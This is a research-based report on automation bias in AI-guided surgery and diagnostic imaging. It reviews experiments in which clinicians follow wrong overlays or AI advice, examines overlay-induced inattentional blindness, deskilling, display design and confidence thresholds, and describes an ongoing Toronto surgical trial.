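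The summary does not give the number of correct overlays, but only 160 fits both published percentages. If the surgeons accepted 123 of those 160, the acceptance rate is 76.9%. Adding the 28 wrong overlays they rejected gives 151 right decisions out of 231, or 65.4%. The counts for correct overlays in this table, and the calculations based on them, are therefore derived from the published percentages, and STITCHES does not report them.

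| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong overlays | 43 | 28 | 71 |
| Correct overlays | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| All overlays | 166 | 65 | 231 |

The surgeons' review reduced the share of wrong overlays only slightly, from 31% of those they saw to 26% of those they accepted. They also rejected more correct overlays than wrong ones. If they had accepted every overlay, they would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than they were.

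Blind acceptance would still be a bad policy, because a surgeon who accepts a bad overlay may cut the main bile duct, while one who rejects a good overlay only loses some help and goes back to the unmarked anatomy. Catching 28 dangerous suggestions may well be worth losing 37 useful ones, but the review missed the other 43 dangerous suggestions.

With only 71 judgments of wrong overlays, the true acceptance rate could plausibly lie between 49% and 72%, even if the judgments were independent. The real uncertainty is greater because the same surgeons made several judgments each. Nineteen surgeons looking at 20 frames could have produced 380 judgments, and STITCHES does not explain why its percentages correspond to only 231. It also does not report how often the surgeons would have chosen the wrong line without an overlay. In some of the 43 acceptances, the surgeon may have already misread the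 anatomy and accepted the overlay because it matched that reading.

### Right without the AI, wrong with it

Researchers need to know what a doctor would have decided alone to separate the AI's influence from the doctor's own errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with predictions from a working AI. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. They recorded automation bias when an expert's first estimate was correct but the AI's prediction and the expert's second estimate were both wrong.

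This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%. That rate isn't directly comparable with the surgeons' 60.6%, because the denominators differ. Morais and colleagues divided by the number of wrong overlays. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all the AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had already been wrong alone. Among the cases where wrong advice could have changed a correct answer, the rate must have been higher than 7%.

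The AI's correct advice also led experts to correct 29 wrong estimates. So when experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, they more often ended up wrong than right. Yet their estimates improved on average. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both results can be true because an estimate can move from 60% to a true value of 50% without affecting any decision, while a shift from 27% to 23% may change which test the patient gets. Similarly, a surgical overlay that traced the edges of tissues more accurately on average would be of little use if its few large errors fell on the bile duct.

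The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumor percentages, and an expert who sees the same image two weeks later may give a different answer even without AI. Some of the 38 harmful changes, and some of the 29 helpful ones, were probably not caused by the AI.

### Learning from results

Surgeons see what happens after they cut, so they might learn from experience when to distrust an AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn this way. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. The physicians read that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, the labels were unrelated to how patients responded. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had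 recovered.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Asked afterwards to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave average ratings of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

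In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients with the favorable label and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively, although the correct rating was zero.

Physicians' belief in the labels limited the evidence they collected. A physician who treats nearly every patient labeled "highly sensitive" sees many recoveries after treatment but has few untreated patients to compare them with. Surgeons have even less to compare, because a surgeon who follows an overlay never finds out what would have happened along a different line. If a wrong line happens to miss every important structure, it will look like good advice.

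In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability predicted how strongly the labels affected treatment. If a hospital asks surgeons how much they trust the software, their answers may therefore not show who is most at risk of being misled.

Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to real decisions. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform and relied on them to report their own profession. They gave participants no information about each patient beyond the labels and did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI. The experiments also lacked a comparison group whose labels came from a human expert, so they show that physicians have trouble unlearning a wrong label, but not that this problem is specific to AI.

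### Advice in words

The co-pilot that the King's College group imagines would propose what to do next, so it is closer to a language model than to a colored overlay. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which Leon and colleagues gave five language models 15 complex cardiac-surgery cases. Surgeons rated the models' answers, then saw experts' reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favorable to unfavorable and 2.59% from unfavorable to favorable. In the five areas that counted most toward the score, they changed 10.16% of all ratings from favorable to unfavorable.

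If the expert answers were right, the surgeons' first reading was too generous about three times as often as it was too harsh. This may be partly because the models scored much higher for understanding the case (0.920 out of 1) than for patient safety (0.507) or avoiding made-up content (0.549). A good summary of the patient's condition gives the reader a reason to trust the plan that follows, even if the plan is dangerous.

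The best of the five models was OpenAI's o1, which current models have overtaken, so the scores are a poor guide to the quality of answers a surgeon would get today. How surgeons judge the answers is less likely to have changed. But some surgeons may have revised their ratings out of deference to the experts, not because they recognized an error. If so, the study partly measured how readily surgeons follow any authoritative answer.

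### Experience and time pressure

Senior surgeons might do better than these averages, and a 2023 experiment gave early support to that idea. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 46%. The most experienced readers were therefore more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right when the suggestion was wrong, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

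Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews this experiment alongside other work on AI and clinical reasoning. He classes evidence from single studies and simulated reading experiments as a "signal", which is weaker than a demonstrated effect. He also describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

More experienced pathologists also relied on the AI less, though the effect was modest. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far experts moved from their first estimate toward the AI's. A score of 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer, so someone who first guessed 20%, saw an AI prediction of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.51. Experts reported their experience in four bands, from under five years to over 15, and reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up. More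 than half of the participants were in the top band, so the average mostly reflects people with long careers.

Experts who were confident in their unaided estimates moved slightly less toward the AI's prediction. But having the prediction made people more confident overall, and those who were most confident in their AI-aided estimates had relied on it more. A surgeon's certainty after looking at an overlay may therefore be an effect of the overlay.

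Time pressure also increased reliance. The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images, and their average reliance rose from 0.48 without it to 0.54 with it. They fell for wrong advice equally often, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely in both conditions. The increase in reliance is better supported.

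The AI also seemed to reduce the harm that rushing did to the experts' accuracy. The countdown raised their average error from 13.6 points to 15.3 without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. Relying on the AI when time is short may therefore be sensible in routine work. But a surgeon is often most rushed when something unusual has happened, such as sudden bleeding from an artery in an unexpected place, and *Evolving surgical teams* warns that AI trained on past cases will struggle with these emergencies. So surgeons may rely on the software most when it is least reliable, although a countdown beside a tissue image only roughly imitates the pressure of a real bleed.

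### Do still frames and planted errors exaggerate the problem?

In a real operation, surgeons who are unsure can pull the tissue aside, turn the camera, clear away more fat, or wait, but they can do none of this with a still frame. They also know that a patient will suffer if they are wrong. They might therefore catch more bad overlays in the operating room than they did in the experiment. STITCHES notes that a test with static frames and a mock AI cannot predict how real systems will perform.

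Live use also causes errors that tests on still images miss. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI ultrasound tool. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, because the angle, pressure and focus of the probe affect the image that the software analyzes. Seeing the AI's result did not improve the operators' biopsy recommendations, which were right 69.8% of the time before and 69.2% afterwards. Five patients are too few to say much about the tool, but the operators' effect on the AI's accuracy matters for surgery.

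A surgeon who has mistaken the main bile duct for the duct of the gallbladder will aim the camera and stretch the tissue accordingly. That view may lead the software to make the same mistake. The surgeon would then see a green zone that matches their error, and would have less reason to stop and check. An experiment that assigns wrong overlays in advance cannot reproduce this, because the AI's errors there don't depend on what the surgeon does.

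Another problem is that nearly a third of the overlays Morais and colleagues showed surgeons contained planted errors. Nobody would knowingly use such an unreliable system in an operating room. With a better AI, surgeons would see far fewer wrong overlays, but they might also catch a smaller share of them, since people tend to watch a machine less closely once they trust it.

The derived counts can be used to estimate what would happen if surgeons' acceptance rates stayed the same. Before review, there were 71 wrong overlays and 160 correct ones, or 0.44 wrong for each correct one. Surgeons accepted 43 of the wrong overlays and 123 of the correct ones, which lowered the ratio to 0.35. Review multiplied the odds of error by 0.79, which is the acceptance rate for wrong overlays divided by the rate for correct ones. This multiplier would be 0 if surgeons rejected every wrong overlay, and 1 if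 they accepted wrong and correct overlays at the same rate.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 overlays. At the same acceptance rates, surgeons would catch 8 of the 20 errors and accept 12. They would also reject about 226 correct overlays. Few surgeons would keep rejecting nearly a quarter of the advice from a system that was right 98% of the time. They would probably start accepting more overlays, including wrong ones. Better AI would still reduce the number of accepted errors, but mainly because it made fewer errors, not because surgeons caught them.

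Doctors also accept computer errors that researchers did not plant. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent clots. A quarter is much lower than the surgeons' 60.6%, which fits the suspicion that laboratory tests exaggerate how often doctors follow errors. But a doctor has time to study a recording and compare it with an earlier one, which a surgeon in the middle of a dissection cannot do with an overlay.

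The surgical experiment may understate the danger because it tested only errors of commission, in which surgeons always had a suggestion to accept or reject. An AI can also fail by leaving a structure unmarked, and then the surgeon has nothing to review. Sánchez reports that in reading experiments, accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. A surgeon who is used to seeing red over the bile duct might likewise take the absence of red as a sign that the duct is somewhere else.

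The Toronto trial is testing AI guidance in live operations but will probably not show how well surgeons catch the AI's mistakes. MedPath lists the trial's outcomes as the Critical View of Safety, the proportion of dissections that stayed above a landmark called the line of safety, surgeons' feedback, and a review of patients' records after 30 days. These can show whether surgeons work more safely with the AI than without it, which matters more to patients than how surgeons handle each overlay. But they don't include how often the overlay was wrong or what the surgeon did about it. To measure that, researchers would have to record what the surgeon intended before seeing the overlay, what the overlay showed, and what the surgeon then did.

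### Would surgeons follow a colleague just as readily?

If doctors accept a colleague's mistakes as often as a machine's, "automation bias" may just be a general tendency to accept bad advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say* with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

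Labeling the advice as coming from an AI or a person made no significant difference to the diagnoses, and wrong advice reduced accuracy about equally in both cases. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. The physicians in the drug experiments showed a similar mismatch between their opinion of the AI and their behavior.

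When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists got both diagnoses wrong and another 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. So after wrong advice, radiologists were wrong about half the time and the other doctors about 62% of the time. Some of those diagnoses would have been wrong without any advice, but the experiment can't show how many because every doctor received advice.

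Chance could explain why some radiologists were misled more often than others, although Gaube and colleagues concluded that individuals vary widely in how susceptible they are. If every radiologist had an even chance of being misled each time, about a quarter would be misled twice and a quarter not at all, which is close to what happened. None of the traits the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who would follow wrong advice, so a hospital that wanted to give the AI only to surgeons who are good at spotting its errors could not use those traits to choose them.

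Colleagues can also influence surgeons' judgment. OR Manager (2025) reports on a review of cognitive biases in surgery that included an experiment in which orthopedic surgeons received cases with an incorrect diagnosis from the referring doctor. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, affected 26.3% of their initial diagnoses and 19.5% of their final ones. The surgeons corrected some of the errors as they worked through the cases, but most remained.

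The objection therefore refutes the idea that doctors have a special weakness for machines, but the surgeon's review is no more reliable if it fails for an ordinary human reason. Errors in software's advice are also harder to contain than errors in a colleague's. A surgeon can ask a human assistant why they think a structure is the bile duct and hear any doubt in the answer. A human assistant who misreads the anatomy affects one operation, while a flaw in an AI model can recur in every hospital that uses it.

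### What long use may do to skill

Surgeons can reject a bad overlay only if they can recognize the anatomy without it. If years of working with overlays weakened that ability, surgeons would get worse at catching bad overlays while everyone came to depend more on their review.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A Polish group followed four centers from September 2021 to March 2022, for three months before the centers introduced AI and three months after. The AI marked suspicious spots on the live video, but doctors used it only for some examinations. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, a Czech news report, gives the results for examinations without AI. Before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found one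 in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. (The report's headline claims that doctors with AI missed 22% of lesions, which misreads the second figure.)

The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but based on the counts, its true size could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. It also took the doctors' rate below 25%, the minimum that the European professional society for endoscopy considers acceptable.

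Whether the doctors lost skill is less clear. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with AI, so the patients may have differed between periods. Marcin Romańczyk, one of its authors, said the team could not tell whether doctors saw less without the AI or had started examining patients differently. The researchers also did not establish whether the drop was reversible. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over years, and a change of habit, such as searching less patiently, seems at least as likely. The effect on the patient would be the same, but a hospital could correct a habit faster than it could rebuild a skill.

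AI can help doctors while it is running. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, it raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always had the AI available might accept its doctors becoming somewhat worse at working without it in exchange for that gain. That trade is harder to justify in surgery, because smoke, blood or unusual anatomy can make an overlay useless halfway through an operation, and the surgeon must then carry on without it.

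The case that AI erodes surgeons' skills rests on argument. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* locates the risk in systems that replace a surgeon's reasoning, not in all use of AI, and its main concern is trainees. An experienced surgeon who starts using overlays already knows the anatomy, while a trainee who gets a prompt at every step may complete the operation without learning why the steps come in that order or what to do when one goes wrong. The article's test is whether the trainee performs as well without the guidance. A training program could run that test on a simulator by switching off the overlay partway through a gallbladder removal and checking whether the trainee can still find the duct.

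## How should AI guidance be shown to the surgeon during an operation?

In the gallbladder experiment that STITCHES summarized, surgeons accepted 60.6% of the wrong overlays, but they saw the advice only as marks on the picture suggesting where to cut. A developer could instead put the advice on a second screen, hold it back until the surgeon asks, offer several options, or leave the picture unmarked when the software is unsure. Surgical experiments have tested where the guidance appears, but the best evidence on timing and explanations comes from radiology.

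### What an overlay can hide

Surgeons who follow colored marks may miss something else in plain view. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which occurs when a person absorbed in one task overlooks a visible but unexpected object. In the best-known demonstration, people watched a video and counted how often a team passed a ball. About half never noticed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

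*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four experiments on whether surgical overlays cause inattentional blindness. The overlays were navigation aids that outlined hidden anatomy, not the output of an AI analyzing the live video, but both kinds put computer-drawn shapes on the image the surgeon is working from.

Dixon and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2013. Thirty-two ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model cadaver. Seventeen saw only the ordinary picture, and 15 saw it with outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The researchers did not mention that the scene contained a screw and a serious hazard, an optic nerve that hung into the sinus. Afterwards they asked increasingly pointed questions, from whether anything had seemed unusual to whether the participant had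 seen a screw.

Of the 17 people who had the ordinary picture, 12 noticed the screw, the displaced nerve or both. Only one of the 15 who had the overlay noticed either. That person saw the screw but not the nerve, although optic nerves were among the structures the overlay outlined. Chance would produce such a large gap less than once in a thousand experiments. But the overlay group steered more accurately, which was the task the overlay was designed to improve.

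Dixon's group then compared an overlay with guidance on a separate monitor. Marcus and colleagues tested several displays on medical students and junior doctors, who used a probe in a model head to find a bulging artery. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues had surgeons and surgical residents watch a recorded operation. The table shows how many people noticed each unexpected object.

| Experiment | Unexpected object | No guidance | Guidance on a separate screen | Overlay |
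|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, first | Screw or displaced nerve | 12 of 17 | Not tested | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon, second | Screw | Not tested | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Dixon, second | Displaced nerve | Not tested | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Marcus | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Swab at the edge of the picture | 7 of 24 | Not tested | 12 of 49 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Suture at the center | 22 of 24 | Not tested | 44 of 49 |

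In the last experiment, workload affected whether participants noticed the swab, but the overlay made no clear difference. Only 3 of the 39 participants who had to count the movements of two instruments noticed it, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues suggest that earlier overlays did harm by adding work, because Dixon's participants had to keep a tracked probe in a camera's line of sight. An AI that reads the surgical video doesn't add this task, so it may distract surgeons less. But people watching a recording don't have to steer an instrument by the overlay, and that steering may be what absorbs a surgeon's attention.

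Hults and colleagues doubt that all of these experiments measured inattentional blindness in the strict sense. Three of them planted two objects at once, and a participant who spots one may start looking for others. Dixon's papers also don't specify which questions determined whether someone had "noticed". These are good reasons to be cautious about the psychological mechanism, but they matter less to patients, because a forgotten swab harms them whatever the reason the surgeon missed it.

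Choosing more capable surgeons would probably not solve the problem. A meta-analysis of 74 samples found little connection between people's cognitive ability scores and their chance of noticing an unexpected object. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers who have different expectations or a different task. In an operating room, an assistant watching an unmarked picture could fill that role, which is one reason to favor surgeon-first distribution.

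### On the picture or beside it

Moving the guidance to a second screen leaves the surgeon's view clear. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*, a review of headsets, raises this option because an overlay can distract from important events even when it lines up perfectly with the anatomy. Guidance on a second screen also doesn't need to line up with the anatomy as exactly.

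The experiments support the idea only in part. In Dixon's second study, more people noticed the screw with a separate monitor than with an overlay, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one experiment in ten. Almost nobody in either group noticed the nerve. Marcus and colleagues found that people with a separate screen missed the clip about as often as people with overlays, and both groups missed it far more often than people with no guidance. The guidance seems to have drawn attention away from the clip on either display. But only ten people used the separate screen, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage.

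A second screen also makes the surgeon look back and forth. Zachmann and colleagues expect augmented-reality glasses to save surgical teams that effort, but they also describe a problem with depth. If software lays a see-through image of a hidden artery over the tissue, the artery can appear to float above the surface, and the surgeon could misjudge how deep it lies. The software must also keep the surgeon's hands and instruments in front of the image, or the view becomes confusing.

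Colored zones on ordinary video avoid some of this because they mark the visible surface. They still cover the tissue, and a surgeon may need to see a slight change in its color or texture. Outlines cover less than solid patches. In Marcus's experiment, 4 of 10 people noticed the clip through a wire mesh and 2 of 10 through a solid overlay, which is too small a difference to show that the mesh helped. *Enhanced Surgeons*, a paper on augmented reality for keyhole surgery, observes that even well-designed studies of clinical results reveal little about how best to draw an overlay.

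One system already in use during stomach cancer operations combines the two arrangements. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* describes a laptop that draws colored outlines around organs and instruments in the surgical video and shows the result on an external monitor. The team can switch off individual categories to reduce clutter, for example keeping the outline of the pancreas but removing the outlines of instruments, which are easy to find without help.

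### Always on or on request

Letting surgeons call up the guidance when they want it seems to offer the benefit with less distraction. But in Marcus's study, 4 of 10 participants with a partly transparent, on-demand overlay noticed the clip, which was no better than the group with an always-on wire mesh.

An overlay shown only on request would mainly help surgeons who already have doubts, and those surgeons can also slow down or call a colleague. A surgeon who confidently mistakes the main bile duct for the gallbladder's duct has no reason to request the overlay.

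*SurgStreamer* (2026) describes software for gallbladder operations that lets the team make requests in advance. For example, someone could ask for an alert if the clip applier appears while the surgeon is still dissecting the triangle between the gallbladder and the liver. The software watches for that event so the surgeon doesn't have to wonder about it at the critical moment. By the paper's criteria, a useful answer must arrive when the event happens, only once per occurrence, and never for an event that didn't happen.

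*SurgStream* (2026) goes further with a model that determines at each step whether to produce text. Its benchmark uses 85 recorded gallbladder removals. An alert about a new phase counts as timely if it comes within 10 seconds of the change, and a reminder to prepare must come in the 60 seconds before the change. The model must also describe each phase within 10 seconds of its end. Surgeons rarely need to be told what comes next, so the reminders to prepare would mainly help the rest of the team.

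Other researchers have built a system that describes the operation as it happens. In an example from *SurgOnAir* (2026), the text described the surgeon bringing in a piece of mesh during a pelvic operation, then described its attachment as that phase began. Text or speech adds no marks to the surgical image, but speech would compete with the team's conversation.

Both projects judge models by how well the models' words match recorded video. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* reviews models that combine images with language and concludes that nobody has yet demonstrated an effect on errors, workload or patients' outcomes. It warns that smoke, bleeding or unfamiliar anatomy can make the models' answers unreliable, and advises against using the models as unverified safety alerts.

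A hospital could also tie the guidance to fixed moments. The overlay might stay off for most of the dissection and come on before the surgeon clips anything, whether or not the surgeon has doubts. That would limit how long the overlay can hide something, while still checking the step where the worst error happens. But this schedule would miss an earlier injury, such as a burn to the duct while the surgeon is clearing fat.

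### One recommendation or several

The King's College group imagines a co-pilot that would list several options. A list seems less likely than a single answer to push the surgeon toward a mistake, because it reminds the surgeon that alternatives exist, but an experiment in radiology gives reason to doubt this.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested how the format of a large language model's advice affected the way radiologists used it. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a report on their 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, radiologists were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors use every day. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the model.

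A list may mislead because it gives the reader several chances to find something plausible without showing why any item is there. The King's College list would add probabilities and confidence intervals, which might help surgeons reject weak options, but surgeons would have to interpret those numbers during the operation. Step-by-step reasoning also takes time to read, so it probably suits a planned pause better than a dissection.

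Janus AI, a tool from Abu Dhabi for robotic urology, shows surgeons examples instead of recommendations. According to The National's *UAE researchers win award for AI tool that helps surgeons during operations* (2026), the surgeon presses a button and sees 30-second clips from three earlier operations at the same stage. The clips may show different ways to do the same step. The developers present the tool as a substitute for asking a colleague when none is available, but it is not yet ready for live use.

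Cesare Stefanini, who oversaw the work, said the clips would show successful procedures. That makes them good teaching material but weak evidence for a decision. If the same maneuver went well in three patients and badly in two others, a surgeon who sees only the successes will think it safer than it is. A library used for decisions would need to include the failures, or at least report their number.

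### Before or after the surgeon commits

Another possible safeguard is to have doctors reach their own judgment before they see the AI's. Pesapane and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study in *European Radiology*, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with AI recommendations, and finally with both the recommendations and heatmaps, which color the areas of the image that most influenced the AI.

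The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like the one radiologists use to grade findings, which made the advice wrong but still plausible. Each of the two rounds with AI included 360 readings with altered advice. In half of them, the recommendation appeared first, and in the other half, the radiologist gave an opinion first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation.

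Without heatmaps, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of the 180 readings where it came first (36.1%). When it came second, they gave up a correct opinion for the altered advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The second measure leaves out cases where the radiologist's first opinion was already wrong. Committing first gave the radiologists little protection, since they still abandoned a correct opinion in at least a third of the readings that began with one.

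Pesapane's group still recommends that radiologists first read the image unaided and document their impression. The better reason to do this may be that it leaves a record. If a surgeon points out the duct and the artery before the overlay is turned on, and the overlay then shows something different, everyone present knows there is a disagreement to resolve. Nobody can tell what the surgeon would have thought unaided if the overlay is on from the start.

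This would take only a few seconds before clipping, when the surgeon should already be confirming the Critical View of Safety. It is less practical during dissection, because the surgeon makes hundreds of small movements and could not announce each one in advance.

### With or without an explanation

With heatmaps, the mammography readers followed the altered advice about half as often. The rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI's recommendation came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. The least experienced readers improved most, from 41.7% to 20% with the AI first, but the most experienced were still wrong in about one in six altered cases.

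The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The radiologists always used heatmaps in the third round, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice could explain part of it. The raw counts for AI-first readings give a 62% reduction in the odds of following altered advice with heatmaps, but the study's adjusted estimate is 44%. Half of the mammograms showed cancer and nearly a third of the advice was wrong, unlike in ordinary screening. Six readers are also too few to show much about the effect of experience.

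A 2022 experiment in the United States gave a less encouraging result. 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI and was wrong for two of the eight. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice. Others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

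When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The boxes also led physicians to follow the advice more readily and after less thought, whether or not it was right, which the researchers called "simple trust".

The two studies made different comparisons, since the X-ray experiment had no group without explanations. Where the explanations came from may matter more than this difference. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists prepared the boxes to fit the advice, so wrong advice came with boxes that supported it. In the mammography study, the researchers altered the AI's category, but AuntMinnieEurope mentions no change to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original analysis, they gave readers evidence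 against the falsified recommendation.

A real AI error is more like the X-ray experiment. If software mistakes the main bile duct for the duct of the gallbladder, a heatmap from the same software may highlight the main bile duct as the reason for its answer. The surgeon would see an explanation that supports the error.

A surgical overlay works much like a local explanation because it points to the place the advice concerns. This makes it quick to use, which is valuable in surgery, but may also lead surgeons to accept the advice too quickly. Text that lists the criteria for a safe cut, as DeepCVS provides in the Toronto trial, at least directs surgeons to separate facts they can check in the image, such as whether only two structures enter the gallbladder.

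### When the software is unsure

Software that marks every structure it recognizes will mark some with low confidence. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* describes a system for gallbladder surgery, built by Endo and colleagues, that marks four landmarks on the video, including the main bile duct and the duct of the gallbladder. The lower the software's confidence in a mark, the more transparent the mark is. The surgeon can take in a faint mark faster than a percentage. But a mark can become too faint to see, and then the surgeon can't tell whether the software detected a duct with low confidence or missed it.

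The absence of an AI mark can lead radiologists to miss cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in *Radiology* in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. In these cases, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. Gaze measurements showed that they looked at these cases less often and for shorter periods. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as evidence that there was nothing to find.

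Showing more prompts can slow readers down. The same readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none, though some of the extra time may reflect harder images.

Doctors do not necessarily use a numerical confidence level, though it might seem clearer than a faint color. The chest X-ray experiment attached a level between 65% and 94% to each piece of advice and found no evidence that it changed physicians' confidence in their final diagnoses. The researchers had chosen the levels at random, so physicians lost nothing by ignoring them, though they could not have known this.

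The confidence required to show a mark depends on how much harm a wrong mark would do. Suppose that following a wrong mark does 50 times as much harm as following a correct one does good. If *p* is the probability that the mark is correct, showing it is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than 50 × (1 − *p*), so *p* must be above about 98%. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%.

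This suggests that green and red zones should have different confidence thresholds. A wrong green zone over the main bile duct could lead the surgeon to cut it, so the software should show green only when confidence is very high. It could show red on weaker evidence, because a wrong red zone usually slows the surgeon down a little. If too many red zones were wrong, however, surgeons would learn to ignore them.

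The display also needs to show when the software cannot judge the picture. If smoke or blood covers the view, a gray border or a short message could show that the guidance has stopped. Surgeons would then be less likely to read an unmarked area as safe. Developers would have to test whether surgeons notice the signal, since the experiments on inattentional blindness give little reason to assume they will.

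### What surgeons want and what live use has tested

Surgeons prefer help with seeing anatomy and risks to help with making decisions. In the survey by Badaloni and colleagues, which used footage from robotic operations on the upper digestive tract, recognizing anatomy had the highest average score for usefulness (4.57), followed by detecting risks (4.45), assistance from a model that combines images and language (3.94), guidance on decisions (3.51), and recognizing the current step (3.36).

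Surgeons therefore rated the co-pilot's main function, advising on what to do next, near the bottom of the list. They may feel they need less help with decisions, or they may trust AI less to give it. Their low rating for step recognition makes sense because they already know which step they are performing.

Also, 42 of the 53 surgeons had never used AI assistance during an operation, so they were imagining a tool they had not tried. Even so, 40 of the 53 expressed confidence in relying on clinically validated tools. Their preferences can help predict which products surgeons will adopt, but not which are safe. Their first choice, anatomy drawn on the picture, resembles the design that kept Dixon's participants from seeing the screw and the displaced nerve.

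Evaluations in real operating rooms have so far dealt mostly with whether the technology works. *Early-stage clinical evaluation of real-time artificial intelligence assistance for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Strasbourg system, which also assessed the Critical View of Safety. The team ran it in the institute's experimental operating rooms. According to BJS Academy, the hardware came through a research partnership with its manufacturer, Nvidia. The team tested feasibility and explored possible uses with people from several professions, but did not set out to measure whether patients did better.

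The Toronto trial (NCT07186803) is a stronger test because it has a randomized comparison group. Its registration lists two hospitals, Toronto General and Toronto Western (Syfrah, 2025). The trial randomizes surgeons rather than individual operations, so no surgeon can learn from the colors in one operation and apply the lesson in the next one without them. The drawback is that operations by the same surgeon tend to resemble each other, so five by one surgeon provide less information than five by different surgeons.

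The surgeons can turn the models off, which is close to how hospitals would use the software and lets a surgeon remove a distracting overlay at once. But if the AI group does no better, the reason could be that the guidance was unhelpful or that the surgeons turned it off during the difficult parts. Syfrah lists observer-reported outcomes during the procedure among the trial's measures, and these could separate the two explanations if the observers note when the colors were on.

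The trial's registration, last updated in January 2026, contains no results and lists final data for the main outcome as expected by the end of June. The trial also cannot show which display is best, because every surgeon in the AI group has the same two models on the same monitor.

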